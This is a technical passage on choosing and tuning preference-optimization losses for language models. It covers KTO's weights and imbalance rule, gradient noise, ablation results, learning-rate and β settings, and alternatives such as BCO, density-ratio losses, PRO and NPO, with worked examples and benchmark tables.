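With p = 0.6 and β = 0.1, the first factor is 1.5^10, or about 58. If the reference model made B 100 times as probable as A, B would still be 1.7 times as probable after training, even though the majority prefers A. In the same setting, Ethayarajh and colleagues show that a KTO update with λ_D = λ_U makes A more probable relative to B. They had earlier claimed that the optimal KTO model would always produce the majority's answer, but their later proof covers only the direction of the update.

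The same calculation shows what the weights do when people disagree about an answer. If a share a of raters approve of it and the rest disapprove, its net push is

βσ(u)(1 − σ(u)) × [aλ_D − (1 − a)λ_U].

KTO pushes an answer up when its approval rate a is greater than λ_U/(λ_D + λ_U). With equal weights, this threshold is 50%. With λ_D = 1.5 and λ_U = 1, it is 40%, so when raters split 55 to 45 over two answers, KTO pushes both of them up.

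### The imbalance rule

When the two kinds of example are unequal in number, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing the weights so that

1 ≤ λ_D n_D / (λ_U n_U) ≤ 1.5,

where n_D and n_U are the numbers of desirable and undesirable examples. Earlier versions of their paper gave an upper limit of 4/3, and Hugging Face still does. The developer keeps the weight of the more common kind at 1 and raises the other.

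For example, a chatbot's logs might contain 1,000 thumbs-up and 9,000 thumbs-down. With λ_U = 1, the undesirable examples have a total weight of 9,000. The desirable examples need a total weight between 9,000 and 13,500, so λ_D should be between 9 and 13.5. The older limit would cap λ_D at 12. If the counts were reversed, λ_D would be set to 1 and λ_U would be between 6 and 9.

The rule has two parts. The larger correction cancels the imbalance in numbers, and a smaller one, of up to 50%, favors desirable examples. The evidence for the smaller correction comes from two sets of experiments, which found different best values. On imbalanced samples from three datasets of human preferences (SHP, HH and OASST), a ratio of 4:3 worked best, whether desirable or undesirable examples were in the minority. On imbalanced samples from UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 supplied the judgments, 1:1 worked best.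 These two results are the endpoints of the older range, 1 to 4/3. Ethayarajh and colleagues report which ratio worked best in these experiments, but not by how much, so a developer has little reason to prefer 1.3 to 1.1 without testing both.

The larger correction is easier to justify in principle, because without it the more common label would dominate training. Ethayarajh and colleagues also trained a usable model with λ_D = 13.33 after discarding 90% of the desirable examples. This shows that such an extreme weight can work, but not that it works better than a moderate one.

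Canceling the imbalance is not always appropriate. At λ_D = 9 and λ_U = 1, the break-even point is 10% approval, the average rate in the chatbot's logs. These weights make sense if satisfied users rarely click, because a thumbs-down then partly reflects who gives feedback. But if 90% of the answers really are bad, the same weights push up an answer that 85% of its raters disliked. A developer should find out why the labels are imbalanced before applying the rule.

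Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025) used the rule in *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* but did not test it against alternatives. They adapted KTO to a model that writes by filling in masked tokens over several passes instead of from left to right. They removed varying numbers of desirable or undesirable examples and always set λ_D n_D = λ_U n_U. Losing desirable examples did much more damage, even though the weights restored the balance. Increasing the weight on the remaining examples can compensate for their smaller number but can't recover the information in the missing answers. The paper lists a principled way to choose λ_D and λ_U as future work.

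### What large weights do to gradient noise

Each training step estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples. If a few examples have very large weights, the estimate depends heavily on which of them are in the batch.

A standard formula for the effective size of a weighted sample gives a rough idea of the cost. It divides the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of their squares. With 1,000 desirable examples at weight 9 and 9,000 undesirable ones at weight 1, the result is

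18,000² / (1,000 × 81 + 9,000) = 3,600.

The average over the 10,000 examples is therefore about as noisy as an average over 3,600 equally weighted ones. At λ_D = 13.5, the effective size falls to about 2,650. A batch of 32 is like having about 12 equally weighted examples in the first case and 8 in the second. The calculation assumes that the gradients of individual examples are similar in size and independent.

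Small batches are also a problem because they can contain no desirable examples. If a tenth of the examples are desirable, a random batch of eight has none 43% of the time, compared with 3% for a batch of 32. With the smaller batches, training alternates between steps that only lower the probability of undesirable answers and steps in which one or two desirable answers dominate.

Jindal and colleagues prove an upper bound on gradient variance that grows with the square of the larger λ. Their result concerns a different source of noise, the random sampling they use to estimate a diffusion model's log probabilities. But large weights amplify both kinds of noise, because multiplying a gradient by 9 multiplies its variance by 81.

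Gradient clipping can also undo part of the weighting. By default, TRL shrinks any gradient whose norm exceeds 1. If batches with heavily weighted examples exceed this limit more often than others, clipping reduces their influence, and the ratio between the influence of good and bad examples will be lower than the developer intended. The gradient norm in the training log shows how often this could be happening.

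A larger effective batch reduces the noise without changing the weights. A developer could also leave λ_D at 1 and draw each desirable example nine times as often, which gives these examples the same average influence with less variation between batches. But the model would then train on the same 1,000 answers nine times in each pass, and might memorize them.

### What the ablations show

Ethayarajh and colleagues tested parts of KTO's design by changing them one at a time, or nearly so. They started from Zephyr-β-SFT, a supervised fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B, and trained each variant for one pass over UltraFeedback. The table gives scores for math (GSM8K), reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard, or BBH) and judged answer quality (AlpacaEval 2).

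| Variant | GSM8K | BBH | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 39.0 | 46.3 | 6.4 |
| Standard KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 12.5 |
| z_0 fixed at zero | 49.5 | 49.0 | 12.1 |
| Logarithmic curve | 42.5 | 43.2 | 7.4 |
| Straight line | 42.0 | 6.1 | 10.3 |
| No reference model, λ_D = 1.75 | 47.5 | 51.6 | 9.7 |

The logarithmic variant minimizes −log σ(u) for desirable answers and −log σ(−u) for undesirable ones. As in DPO, its gradient grows as an example moves further in the wrong direction. This change removed most of KTO's gain on GSM8K and all of it on BBH, and brought both scores to within 3 points of DPO's. The result supports the idea that giving less weight to badly wrong examples helps on this dataset. However, on TyDi QA, a multilingual question-answering test, KTO scored 31.2 and the logarithmic variant 36.6.

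If a straight line replaces the logistic curve, every example is pushed with the same strength, λβ, however far it has already moved. Training this way lowered the BBH score from 46.3 to 6.1. This is consistent with the failure of the earlier baseline with fixed coefficients, which also had nothing to stop it from lowering the probability of bad answers.

The evidence for z_0 is weaker here. All the GSM8K scores are multiples of half a point, as they would be if the test used only 200 problems. In that case, the standard error of the difference between two scores would be about 5 points, more than the 4-point drop when z_0 was zero. The 11-point drop with the logarithmic curve would be a little over two standard errors. These estimates don't include the variation between training runs.

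Jindal and colleagues provide better evidence that some kind of reference point helps. They subtracted the batch's average implied reward, computed from the real prompt-answer pairs instead of the mismatched ones KTO uses to estimate z_0. Without this term, judges preferred the trained model to the original 5.3 to 9.3 percentage points less often, depending on β and the learning rate. The test set had 1,500 prompts, and the 90% confidence interval for the main result was only about ±2 points. The experiment therefore supports centering the rewards in general, but not KTO's mismatched-pair estimate in particular.

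These comparisons barely support the imbalance rule. UltraFeedback's pairs contain equal numbers of desirable and undesirable answers, so most of the variants have a ratio of 1. The variant with λ_D = 1.75 is outside the recommended range, but it also has no reference model, so its scores can't show the effect of λ_D alone.

### The default does not penalize bad answers more

Calling KTO loss-averse is misleading about how developers normally use it, but people often do so because of its name and origins. Hugging Face says it weights the two kinds of example asymmetrically "to reflect human loss aversion", and *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) describes it as "encoding loss aversion through asymmetric saturation".

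λ_D and λ_U both default to 1, including in Hugging Face's software. The logistic curve flattens equally in both directions, so it doesn't favor either label. When the numbers of desirable and undesirable examples differ, the recommended range gives desirable examples at least as much total weight as undesirable ones. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that this makes KTO more sensitive to gains than to losses, the opposite of what Kahneman and Tversky found in people. They make an exception for tasks such as preventing toxicity, where avoiding bad output matters most and a developer might give undesirable examples more weight.

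The reference point makes KTO push harder on one kind of answer than the other, but which kind depends on how the answers' implied rewards have moved. Suppose β = 0.1, z_0 = 10 and the weights are equal. A desirable answer whose implied reward has risen by 10 has u = 0 and gets the maximum push. An undesirable answer whose implied reward has fallen by 10 has u = −2 and gets only 42% as much. As long as training moves both kinds of answer the right way, the push weakens sooner on the undesirable ones. If both had moved the wrong way by 10, the undesirable answer would get the larger push.

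### Learning rate and β

Even when the weights are well chosen, training can go wrong if the learning rate is too high. Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that the implied rewards of desirable and undesirable examples then both fall. This isn't visible in the margin, but TRL also logs the two rewards separately, as "rewards/chosen" and "rewards/rejected". If both are falling, it makes sense to lower the learning rate before changing λ_D, because a larger λ_D would hide the symptom and add noise.

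Published recommendations for the learning rate differ. Ethayarajh and colleagues use 5 × 10⁻⁶ by default. Hugging Face uses 10⁻⁶ and advises against exceeding it for most models when β is 0.1, although it gives a general range of 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 5 × 10⁻⁶. Nechnech and colleagues used 10⁻⁶ for KTO and half that for DPO. Jindal and colleagues compared rates of 10⁻⁶ and 5 × 10⁻⁶ at β = 0.2. When the model had a reference point, the win rates were almost identical, at 64.7% and 64.8%. Without one, the higher rate did slightly worse, with a win rate of 55.5% against 57.4%. A reasonable compromise is to start at 10⁻⁶ and raise the rate only if both rewards behave well.

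Hugging Face also recommends a lower learning rate when β is lower. With a lower β, the model can move much further from its reference before the loss's push fades. At β = 0.1, the push drops to 7% of its maximum when the implied reward is 40 away from z_0. At β = 0.01, that distance is 400. A lower β also reduces the maximum push, 0.25λβ, but AdamW's rescaling of each step cancels most of that reduction.

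A very low β also removes most of the difference between KTO and simpler training. When Ethayarajh and colleagues trained a model with KTO on desirable examples alone, it averaged 29.6 across six benchmarks with β = 0.01, almost the same as the 29.7 from SFT, and 31.1 with β = 0.1. The similarity at low β follows from the formula, because u stays close to zero and every desirable answer keeps nearly the same push, as it does in SFT. They found 0.1 close to the best value in most settings, so it is a sensible starting point, with lower values reserved for cases where KTO seems to give almost no weight to hard but correct examples.

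## Choosing among other losses for unpaired or one-sided feedback

KTO is one of several losses that accept answers labeled one at a time. The alternatives differ in how strongly they keep changing the probability of an answer that training has already made more or less likely. They also have different requirements. Some assume that the reference model wrote the answers, and others need examples of both good and bad answers. None has beaten KTO in every comparison, so developers should choose based on the feedback they have more than on published rankings.

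### Binary classifier optimization

Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, train the language model as if it were a classifier that separates good answers from bad ones. The classifier's score is the scaled implied reward, r = βR. The loss of binary classifier optimization (BCO) is

−log σ(r − δ) for a desirable answer, and

−ω(x) log σ(δ − r) for an undesirable one,

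where δ is a reference point and ω(x) is a weight that depends on the prompt.

The justification comes from comparing this loss with DPO's. For a pair with scaled rewards r_w and r_l, the DPO loss is log(1 + e^(r_l − r_w)). With δ = 0 and ω = 1, the two classifier losses add up to

log(1 + e^(r_l − r_w) + e^(−r_w) + e^(r_l)).

The two extra terms are positive, so the classifier loss is always greater than the DPO loss. Minimizing the classifier loss therefore lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss. Setting δ halfway between the average rewards of the desirable and undesirable answers makes this bound tighter. For example, if r_w = 3 and r_l = 1, the DPO loss is 0.13, while the classifier loss is 1.36 with δ = 0 and 0.63 with δ = 2.

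BCO's weights are βσ(δ − r) for a desirable answer and ω(x)βσ(r − δ) for an undesirable one. The push on a bad answer fades as the answer becomes less likely and never exceeds ω(x)β. It stays strong on answers that have moved the wrong way, including mislabeled ones, while KTO's weakens. The logarithmic variant of KTO uses the same curve as BCO.

The shift also has a drawback. By moving BCO closer to DPO, it makes BCO less sensitive to a shared fall in the probabilities of good and bad answers. Suppose their average scaled rewards fall to −3 and −5. Without a shift, a typical good answer gets 95% of the maximum push. With δ = −4, it gets only 27%, because the reference point has fallen too. KTO doesn't have this weakness, because its z_0 can't follow the rewards below zero. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026), which builds on BCO, raises the separate concern that reference points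 computed from batches introduce bias.

The prompt weight ω(x) adjusts for good and bad examples coming from different kinds of prompts. If a chatbot writes well but codes badly, most of its thumbs-up will come from writing prompts and most of its thumbs-down from coding prompts. BCO fits a small classifier that predicts from the prompt alone whether the label was a thumbs-up, and sets ω(x) to the predicted odds of a thumbs-up. A thumbs-down on a prompt with an 80% chance of a thumbs-up gets a weight of 4, and one on a prompt with a 20% chance gets 0.25.

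Unless the two labels are equally common, these odds differ from the ratio BCO needs. With 1,000 thumbs-up and 9,000 thumbs-down, an uncorrected classifier would give a typical prompt a weight of about 1/9. BCO averages each kind of label separately, so the downward push would be nine times too weak. The weighting also reduces the influence of complaints about coding, even though coding may be what the developer most wants to fix.

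Jung and colleagues tested the shift and prompt weighting separately and together on StableLM-2-1.6B. They took GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers from UltraFeedback, counted a helpfulness score of 5 as a thumbs-up and anything lower as a thumbs-down, and had GPT-4 compare the trained model's answers with GPT-3.5-Turbo's. The model trained with the plain classifier loss won 12.18% of comparisons. Adding the shift alone raised this to 13.75%, prompt weighting alone to 14.84%, and both to 16.16%. With one prompt classifier instead of an ensemble of eight, the full method won only 14.60%, which means much of the gain depended on estimating the odds well.

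A more controlled experiment gives stronger evidence for prompt weighting. Jung and colleagues drew good answers mainly from one group of tasks and bad answers mainly from another, and varied the share of prompts that had both kinds of answer. When 25% of prompts had both, KTO and unweighted BCO did worse than the SFT model on the tasks that supplied most of the bad answers, while weighted BCO did better than the SFT model.

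### Density-ratio losses

Density-ratio losses start from an assumption about where the labeled answers came from. Suppose the reference model wrote them and users liked a share t. The reference distribution is then a mixture of the liked answers, p⁺, and the disliked ones, p⁻:

π_ref = t p⁺ + (1 − t) p⁻.

*Direct Density Ratio Optimization* (Higuchi and Suzuki, 2025) trains the model π to match p⁺. If π stands in for p⁺, the mixture implies an estimate of p⁻, which is 2π_ref − π when t is one half. The loss, DDRO, raises the probability of good answers under π and of bad answers under this estimate. For the same t, and leaving out constants, the loss is −log q for a good answer and −log(2 − q) for a bad one, where q = π/π_ref for that answer.

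Higuchi and Suzuki prove that, if the mixture assumption holds and the model is flexible enough, more data brings π closer to p⁺ whatever structure people's preferences have. DPO has no such guarantee, because its preference model can't represent a cycle in which people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. But p⁺ raises the probability of good answers only modestly. If 50% of users like the average answer, p⁺ makes an answer that 80% like only 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 times as probable, and makes no answer more than twice as probable.

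DDRO is unstable because its weight on a bad answer, q/(2 − q), grows without limit as q approaches 2. Doubling the probability of a whole answer takes a rise of about 0.69 in its log probability, and at 0.69 the weight is already above 300. For a 200-token answer, that is a rise of 0.0035 per token, which ordinary fluctuations in training could easily cause.

Higuchi and Suzuki did see spikes in the gradient, and they suppressed them by passing each example's loss through log σ. For t = 1/2, this changes the weights to q/(2 + q) and q/(4 − q). The spike at q = 2 disappears, but a good answer's weight now shrinks as the answer becomes less probable. Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues point out in *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (2026) that the change also invalidates the convergence proof. Their replacement, RDRO, estimates p⁺/π_ref,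 which can't exceed 1/t under the same assumption. Its loss is (1 + t) log(1 + q) − log q for a good answer and (1 − t) log(1 + q) for a bad one.

DIL, a family of losses derived from imitation learning, estimates similar ratios. Integrating the weights that Chen and colleagues list gives the DIL losses in the table. Each term in these losses contains only one answer, so they can use unpaired data. DIL-BCE is BCO with β = 1, no shift and no prompt weights.

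| Loss (t = 1/2) | Good answer | Bad answer | Good weight | Bad weight | Limit on bad weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDRO | −log q | −log(2 − q) | 1 | q/(2 − q) | None |
| DDRO, smoothed | −log(1 + q/2) | −log(2 − q/2) | q/(2 + q) | q/(4 − q) | 1, at q = 2 |
| RDRO | 1.5 log(1 + q) − log q | 0.5 log(1 + q) | (2 − q)/(2 + 2q) | q/(2 + 2q) | 0.5 |
| DIL-BCE | log(1 + 1/q) | log(1 + q) | 1/(1 + q) | q/(1 + q) | 1 |
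| DIL-UKL | −log q | q | 1 | q | None |
| DIL-LSIF | −q | q²/2 | q | q² | None |

All six losses stop lowering a bad answer's probability once it is far below the reference model's. They differ most when a bad answer has become more probable. If its log probability has risen by 3, its weight is 0.95 under DIL-BCE, 20 under DIL-UKL and 403 under DIL-LSIF. Changes of this size are common for long answers, so only the losses that cap this weight look safe for them. RDRO also starts lowering a good answer's probability once q exceeds 2, which keeps the model close to the reference.

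Comparisons of DDRO with KTO on AlpacaEval have given opposite results. Higuchi and Suzuki trained three Pythia models and LLaMA 7B on single labels from UltraFeedback. KTO beat DDRO on AlpacaEval by 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points, a gap they call slight. DDRO led by 2.9 to 4.9 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Takahashi and colleagues used a similar dataset with newer models. On Llama 3 8B, KTO scored 9.3 on AlpacaEval, compared with 15.7 for DDRO and 17.3 for RDRO.

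The learning rate may explain much of the reversal. Higuchi and Suzuki trained KTO at 5 × 10⁻⁶, ten times the rate they used for DDRO, while Takahashi and colleagues used 5 × 10⁻⁷ for every method. The two studies also used different models and judges. Neither study supports a general ranking of KTO and DDRO. The evidence for RDRO over DDRO is somewhat stronger, because the two had the same settings and three runs each. But RDRO was clearly better only on the dataset with one answer per prompt. When each prompt had both a good and a bad answer, the two were about equal.

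Neither study tested the mixture assumption under conditions where it holds, because UltraFeedback's answers came from many models other than the reference model in each experiment. The density-ratio losses can evidently work when the assumption fails, but the convergence proofs then don't apply.

### What contrastive losses leave undetermined

DPO does not fully determine the two log probabilities. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call this problem "likelihood underdetermination" and trace it to a missing part of the loss.

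When the DPO loss is averaged over every answer that could appear in the data, it has the same gradient as a sum of two terms. The first is −βs(y) log π(y|x), where s(y) is the chance that y beats a random other answer, minus one half. This term scores each answer separately, so a thumbs-up or a numerical rating can replace s(y). The second term is a regularizer that compares the implied rewards of every pair of answers and is smallest when they are equal. If all possible answers have equal implied rewards, the model must match the reference, because both sets of probabilities sum to one. But ordinary DPO computes the regularizer only on the labeled pair, whose two rewards can be equal at any level, so the model doesn't have to match the reference.

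Summing over all possible answers is impossible, so Guo and colleagues group all the unlabeled ones into a single "hyper response". Its probability is almost exactly 1 under both models, so its implied reward is close to zero, and they set it to zero in practice. Their method, PRO, then adds two comparisons to the DPO loss for each pair:

−log σ(r_w − r_l) − ½[log σ(r_w) + log σ(−r_w)] − ½[log σ(r_l) + log σ(−r_l)].

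The added terms pull each scaled reward toward zero. The chosen weight becomes β[σ(r_l − r_w) − σ(r_w) + ½], and the rejected weight becomes β[σ(r_l − r_w) + σ(r_l) − ½]. The table shows both weights for the example pair from the first section, with β = 0.1.

| Situation | Implied rewards before β | DPO, both weights | PRO, chosen | PRO, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0 and 0 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
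| Chosen up, rejected down | +2 and −8 | 0.027 | 0.022 | 0.008 |
| Both down | −4 and −14 | 0.027 | 0.037 | −0.003 |

When the probabilities of both responses have fallen, PRO pushes the chosen one up harder and stops pushing the rejected one down. The weights are still equal at the start, so the chosen response's probability can fall at first. The overlap between the two gradients explains why this fall begins, and underdetermination explains why DPO doesn't correct it. The two explanations are compatible, although Guo and colleagues present underdetermination as the root cause.

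For single labels, PRO's upward push on an answer's log probability is β[s − α(σ(r) − ½)]. Here α sets the strength of the regularizer, and s is ½ for a good answer and −½ for a bad one when the data is balanced. With α = 2.5 and β = 0.1, the push on a bad answer is downward until its log probability is 8.5 below the reference model's, and upward beyond that point. Such a stopping point exists only if α is greater than 1.

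Guo and colleagues started from a Mistral 7B model that had already had supervised fine-tuning, trained it on UltraFeedback, and reported each method's best result over five values of β. On AlpacaEval 2, PRO scored 20.2 with pairs and 20.5 with single labels, compared with 18.4 for DPO and 17.4 for KTO. The gap was wider on IFEval, which tests whether models follow explicit instructions. There PRO scored 29.0 with pairs and 30.1 with single labels, compared with 25.7 for KTO and 19.2 for DPO. PRO can also use numerical ratings. Training on four rated answers per prompt instead of two raised its TruthfulQA score from 45.9 to 49.5 but hardly changed its scores on two of the other three benchmarks.

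### When all the feedback is bad

A developer may have only examples of what a model should not write, such as flagged toxic replies or private text it has memorized. The simplest way to train on these examples is gradient ascent, which minimizes their log probability, log π(y|x). This loss has no minimum because a log probability can fall without limit, and the weight on every answer is always 1. When an answer's log probability has fallen by 10, the answer is about 22,000 times less probable, but its weight is still 1. Gradient ascent also doesn't control which answers gain the lost probability.

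Negative preference optimization (NPO) addresses the first problem. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, drop the chosen response from the DPO loss, which leaves

(2/β) log(1 + (π/π_ref)^β).

The NPO loss is the bad-answer half of BCO without the shift or the prompt weight, multiplied by 2/β. It can't go below zero. Its gradient weight is 2σ(βR), where R is the answer's log-probability under the model minus its log-probability under the reference model. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the answer becomes less probable than it was under the reference model. At β = 0.1, it is 0.54 after the log-probability falls by 10 and 0.04 after it falls by 40. As β approaches zero, the weight stays near 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

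To see how much this slows the collapse, suppose the answer's gradient stays fixed and gradient ascent lowers its log probability by 1 per step. A fall of 40 then takes 40 steps with gradient ascent and about 290 with NPO at β = 0.1. A fall of 80 takes 80 steps with gradient ascent and about 15,000 with NPO. Under NPO, the log probability keeps falling indefinitely, but the total fall grows only roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps.

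Zhang and colleagues tested NPO on TOFU, a benchmark in which a model must forget facts about invented authors. NPO-based methods gave reasonable results when the model had to forget half of the training data, whereas earlier methods struggled with a tenth. The NPO versions that achieved this also trained on examples the model was supposed to retain, so the result doesn't show that NPO alone can preserve a model's abilities.

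NPO uses the reference model only to measure how far the bad answer has fallen, and leaves all other answers unconstrained. Something else has to keep them stable, either examples of text the model should still produce or a penalty for moving away from the reference model across its whole output. Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024) take the second approach in *Preference Optimization as Probabilistic Inference*. They maximize

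c × average log π(good answers) − (1 − c) × average log π(bad answers) − κ KL(π_ref ‖ π).

Setting c to 1 uses only good answers, and setting it to 0 uses only bad ones. The weights c and 1 − c stay constant during training, so only the KL term limits how far the model moves from the reference model. Abdolmaleki and colleagues trained both control policies and a language model, and found that learning from bad answers alone works if κ, the weight on the KL term, is large enough.

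A small example shows how large. Suppose a prompt has one good and one bad answer, each with probability ½ under the reference model, and c = 0. Apart from a constant, the objective is

(κ/2 − 1) log π(bad) + (κ/2) log π(good).

If κ is less than 2, the first coefficient is negative and the objective grows without limit as the bad answer's probability approaches zero. At κ = 2, the best model gives only the good answer, even though no one labeled that answer good. This is possible because removing the bad answers from the reference model's output leaves the good ones. At κ = 3, the best model still gives the bad answer a probability of 25%. More generally, κ must be at least 1 divided by the share of bad answers in the reference model's output. If only 5% are bad, κ must be at least 20.

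This reasoning assumes that the bad answers are typical of what the reference model writes. If they came from elsewhere, the reference model may give them almost no probability, and the KL term barely penalizes lowering it further. Even with on-policy data, any one long answer makes up a far larger share of a finite dataset than of the model's possible output. The KL term therefore protects the model only to the extent that training on one answer also affects similar ones.

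Guo and colleagues tested how strong the restraint must be when almost all the feedback is negative. They discarded 99% of the good answers in Anthropic-HH, a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, and trained Pythia 6.9B on the rest. They multiplied the loss on the remaining good answers to balance them against the bad ones. KTO won only 22.6% of comparisons with the dataset's preferred answers, and PRO with α = 2.5 won 5.6%. Both models produced repetitive, meaningless text. PRO's win rate rose to 35.2% at α = 10 and 57.2% at α = 17.5, above the 53.4% it had reached on the full dataset, then fell to 52.0% at α = 25.

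Increasing β by a factor of 10 or 100 didn't help, although it also makes the probability of bad answers stop falling sooner. Guo and colleagues attribute the difference to the regularizer's maximum strength, which is α times the maximum strength of the label's push for any β. The experiment is good evidence that nearly one-sided data needs a strong restraint, but weaker evidence that PRO is better than KTO, because the 57.2% is the best of four settings and KTO has no equivalent of α to tune.

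### Unpaired training of a diffusion language model

All these losses need the probability of a whole answer, which a diffusion language model can't compute exactly because it can fill in the masked tokens in many different orders. Jindal and colleagues estimate it by masking a random number of the answer's tokens, adding up the log probabilities the model gives to the original tokens in those positions, and scaling the sum to the full length of the answer. If 25 of an answer's 100 tokens are masked and their log probabilities sum to −20, the estimate is −80. Averaged over many random masks, the estimate is a lower bound on the true log probability.

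ELBO-KTO uses the estimated implied reward R̂ in the KTO loss and replaces z_0 with the batch average b, so u becomes β(R̂ − b). Like BCO's δ, b can fall when the rewards all fall together.

The main experiment started from LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a diffusion model. One version, trained on about 13,500 labeled answers from a mixed dataset, won 65.9% of comparisons with the original model on held-out prompts. Another, trained on UltraFeedback, won 62.3%. The desirable answers in the two test sets won 70.1% and 61.6% of comparisons with the original model's answers. A second judge model gave almost the same win rates. The UltraFeedback version also improved from 79.5 to 82.8 on GSM8K, while its scores on four other benchmarks changed by less than a point.

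LLaDA 1.5, trained from the same model on about 350,000 pairs, won 57.2% and 60.3%. The experiment shows that KTO can work with noisy estimates of the log probability, though only for one base model. It doesn't show that single labels are more efficient than pairs, because ELBO-KTO had the advantage of training on data from the same sources as the test prompts.

### Matching the loss to the feedback

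| Feedback at hand | Losses that accept it | What else the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of answers to the same prompt | DPO, PRO; any single-label loss after splitting the pairs | For splitting, chosen responses that are good in themselves |
| Good and bad labels on similar prompts | KTO, BCO without prompt weights, RDRO, DIL-BCE, PRO | A learning rate tuned for each loss |
| Good and bad labels on different kinds of prompt | BCO with prompt weights | A reliable prompt classifier, corrected for unequal label counts |
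| Good and bad labels on the reference model's own answers | The losses above, with the best theoretical case for RDRO | An estimate of the share of good answers |
| Numerical ratings | PRO | Preferably several rated answers per prompt |
| Almost all bad | PRO with a large α | Validation data for tuning α |
| Only good | SFT, KTO, Abdolmaleki and colleagues' loss with c = 1 | Nothing further for SFT; a reference model for the others |
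| Only bad | NPO, Abdolmaleki and colleagues' loss with c = 0 | Examples to preserve for NPO; a large enough κ for the other |
| Single labels for a diffusion model | ELBO-KTO | Several random maskings of each answer |

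## Deciding how many good and bad examples to use

After choosing a loss, a developer still has to decide how many good and bad examples to collect and what quality they need to be. Much of KTO's reputation for needing less feedback than DPO rests on three experiments by its inventors. More teams have studied which answers are worth collecting.

### Three ways to count the cost

A method is sample-efficient if it reaches a given level of performance with less data. This can mean collecting fewer labels, training on fewer answers, or using less computation.

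The table shows what one pass over 10,000 preference pairs would use, with 32 examples per update. Each pair contains two answers and required one judgment. A DPO example is a pair, and a KTO example is a single answer. The last column measures computation in forward passes, assuming that answers are equally long and a backward pass takes as much computation as two forward passes. DPO then needs the equivalent of four forward passes per answer, three for the trained model and one for the reference model. KTO needs six because it also runs a mismatched answer through both models to estimate z_0.

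| Training run | Judgments | Answers seen | Updates | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, all pairs | 10,000 | 20,000 | 313 | 80,000 |
| KTO, both answers of each pair | 10,000 | 20,000 | 625 | 120,000 |
| KTO, one answer per pair | 10,000 | 10,000 | 313 | 60,000 |
| KTO, 90% of good answers discarded | 10,000 | 11,000 | 344 | 66,000 |
| DPO, half the pairs | 5,000 | 10,000 | 157 | 40,000 |

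If every run reached the same score, we could compare their efficiency by the labels, answers and computation they used. On the full data, DPO and KTO would use the same number of labels and answers, but KTO would take 50% more computation. KTO on one answer per pair would use fewer answers and less computation than full DPO, but just as many labels, because someone still had to compare the two answers in each pair. It would save labeling effort only if users rated single answers directly. DPO on half the pairs would use no more labels, answers or computation than one-answer KTO, so any claim that KTO is more efficient needs that run as a control.

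The method that needs the least computation for a given improvement can also change with model size. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) reports that with 1.5 billion parameters, SFT needed 0.010 GPU-hours per percentage point gained and DPO needed 0.018. With 7 billion parameters, SFT needed 9.2 because it gained only 0.6 points, while DPO needed 0.75.

### Training KTO on less data

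In their most extreme test, Ethayarajh and colleagues trained Llama-7B with KTO after randomly discarding more and more of the desirable examples. GPT-4 compared the model's answers with those SFT would use as targets. With 90% of the desirable examples removed and λ_D raised to 13.33 under the imbalance rule, KTO still did at least as well as DPO trained on the full dataset.

DPO was a weak baseline, though. In the same series of experiments, preference training gave models of up to 7 billion parameters virtually no gain over SFT alone. The cut also removed only 45% of the training answers, because all the undesirable examples stayed.

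Only this paper supports the 90% result. In contrast, KTO collapsed when Guo and colleagues discarded 99% of the good answers, and losing desirable examples damaged Jindal and colleagues' diffusion model.

The second test used Mistral-7B and OpenAssistant, a dataset with several human-written answers to many prompts. Keeping one answer per prompt removed 72% of the training data. GPT-4 again compared the results with the SFT targets.

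| Model | Win rate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B without preference training | 52.5% | ±3.7 |
| DPO | 60.0% | ±3.7 |
| KTO, all answers | 65.2% | ±3.6 |
| KTO, one answer per prompt | 63.1% | ±3.6 |
| Mistral's own instruction-tuned version | 62.1% | ±3.1 |

One-answer KTO beat DPO by 3.1 points, about one standard error of the difference. This supports the claim that KTO did about as well as DPO with far fewer answers, but not that it did better. The difference was clearer in human evaluation, where judges preferred KTO's answers to the SFT targets in 72.9% of 214 comparisons and DPO's in 62.1%. However, they judged the KTO model trained on all the answers, so their ratings don't show how well KTO works with fewer.

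For the third test, Ethayarajh and colleagues used KTO to train a 7-billion-parameter model, Zephyr-β-SFT, on only one answer from each UltraFeedback pair. It scored 50.0 on GSM8K, compared with 53.5 for KTO on both answers and 40.0 for DPO on all the pairs. The averages over six benchmarks were 39.7, 39.9 and 36.1, respectively. The 10-point lead over DPO on GSM8K is about two standard errors, by the earlier estimate for that benchmark.

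This is the best of the three tests, because one-answer KTO and DPO would have made the same number of updates if both used 32 examples per step. But it doesn't show how much data DPO needed. DPO raised the GSM8K score by only one point, so it might have done just as well with half the pairs.

### How KTO and DPO compare elsewhere

Other teams have compared the two methods on the same or closely matched data, with mixed results. *Bathys* (2026), which describes a family of web-search agents, tested them on 200 questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* used GSM8K and repeated its 1.5-billion-parameter runs with three random seeds. The AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench scores come from Guo and colleagues' UltraFeedback runs. In *DSTC*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained the 15-billion-parameter code model StarCoder2 on programs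 it had written itself, before and after cleaning up the pairs. The table gives their results on HumanEval, a set of programming problems.

| Task | Model size | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 9B | 49.5 | 57.0 |
| Web search | 27B | 63.5 | 66.5 |
| School math, mean of three runs | 1.5B | 49.1 | 51.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 7B | 18.4 | 17.4 |
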